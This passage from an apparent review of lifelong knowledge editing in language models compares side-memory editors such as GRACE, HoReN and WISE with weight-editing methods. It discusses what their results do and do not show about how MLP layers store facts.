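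*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) reports a similar pattern after 1,000 sequential edits. GRACE was strong on specificity, while two retrieval-based editors, LTE and RECIPE, were better balanced across the three measures. The paper's method, LightEdit, selects relevant edits to put in the prompt and lowers or raises the probabilities of particular tokens.

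### What side memories can reveal about the original weights

GRACE and HoReN keep their edits through 10,000 additions, so a long series of edits doesn't have to destroy the earlier ones. This fits the view that interference causes much of the forgetting in weight editors. But any editor that leaves old entries alone would avoid this interference, however the model stored its original facts, so the result doesn't show that those facts are crowded into one matrix.

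The location of a successful side memory is also weak evidence of where the model stores facts. WISE worked well at layer 26 of LLaMA-2-7B, far above the layers around layer 5 that causal tracing identifies in the same model. In GPT-OSS-20B, Fang and colleagues attached HoReN to an attention layer and still measured 99% efficacy. Generalization was lower, at 66% to 69%, which they attribute to the lack of an MLP key there. But they tested only this location in that model, so the model itself could be the cause.

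Liu and colleagues compared ManiEdit, which changes weights, with the side-memory editors SERAC, GRACE and MELO. ManiEdit scored highest on nearly all the paraphrase tests, which they take as a sign that the model has internalized the new knowledge. However, HoReN raised generalization from 7% to 93% without changing the original weights, mainly by changing how it matched questions to entries. A high paraphrase score can therefore come from better matching alone.

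Side memories provide some evidence about keys. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that, in the models they tested, the direction of an MLP's hidden activation identifies a fact better than its length does. A down-projection receives the same kind of vector, so its inputs may contain enough information to tell facts apart. The results don't show whether the matrix W uses that information to return a stored fact, because HoReN looks up its own values instead of reading them from W.
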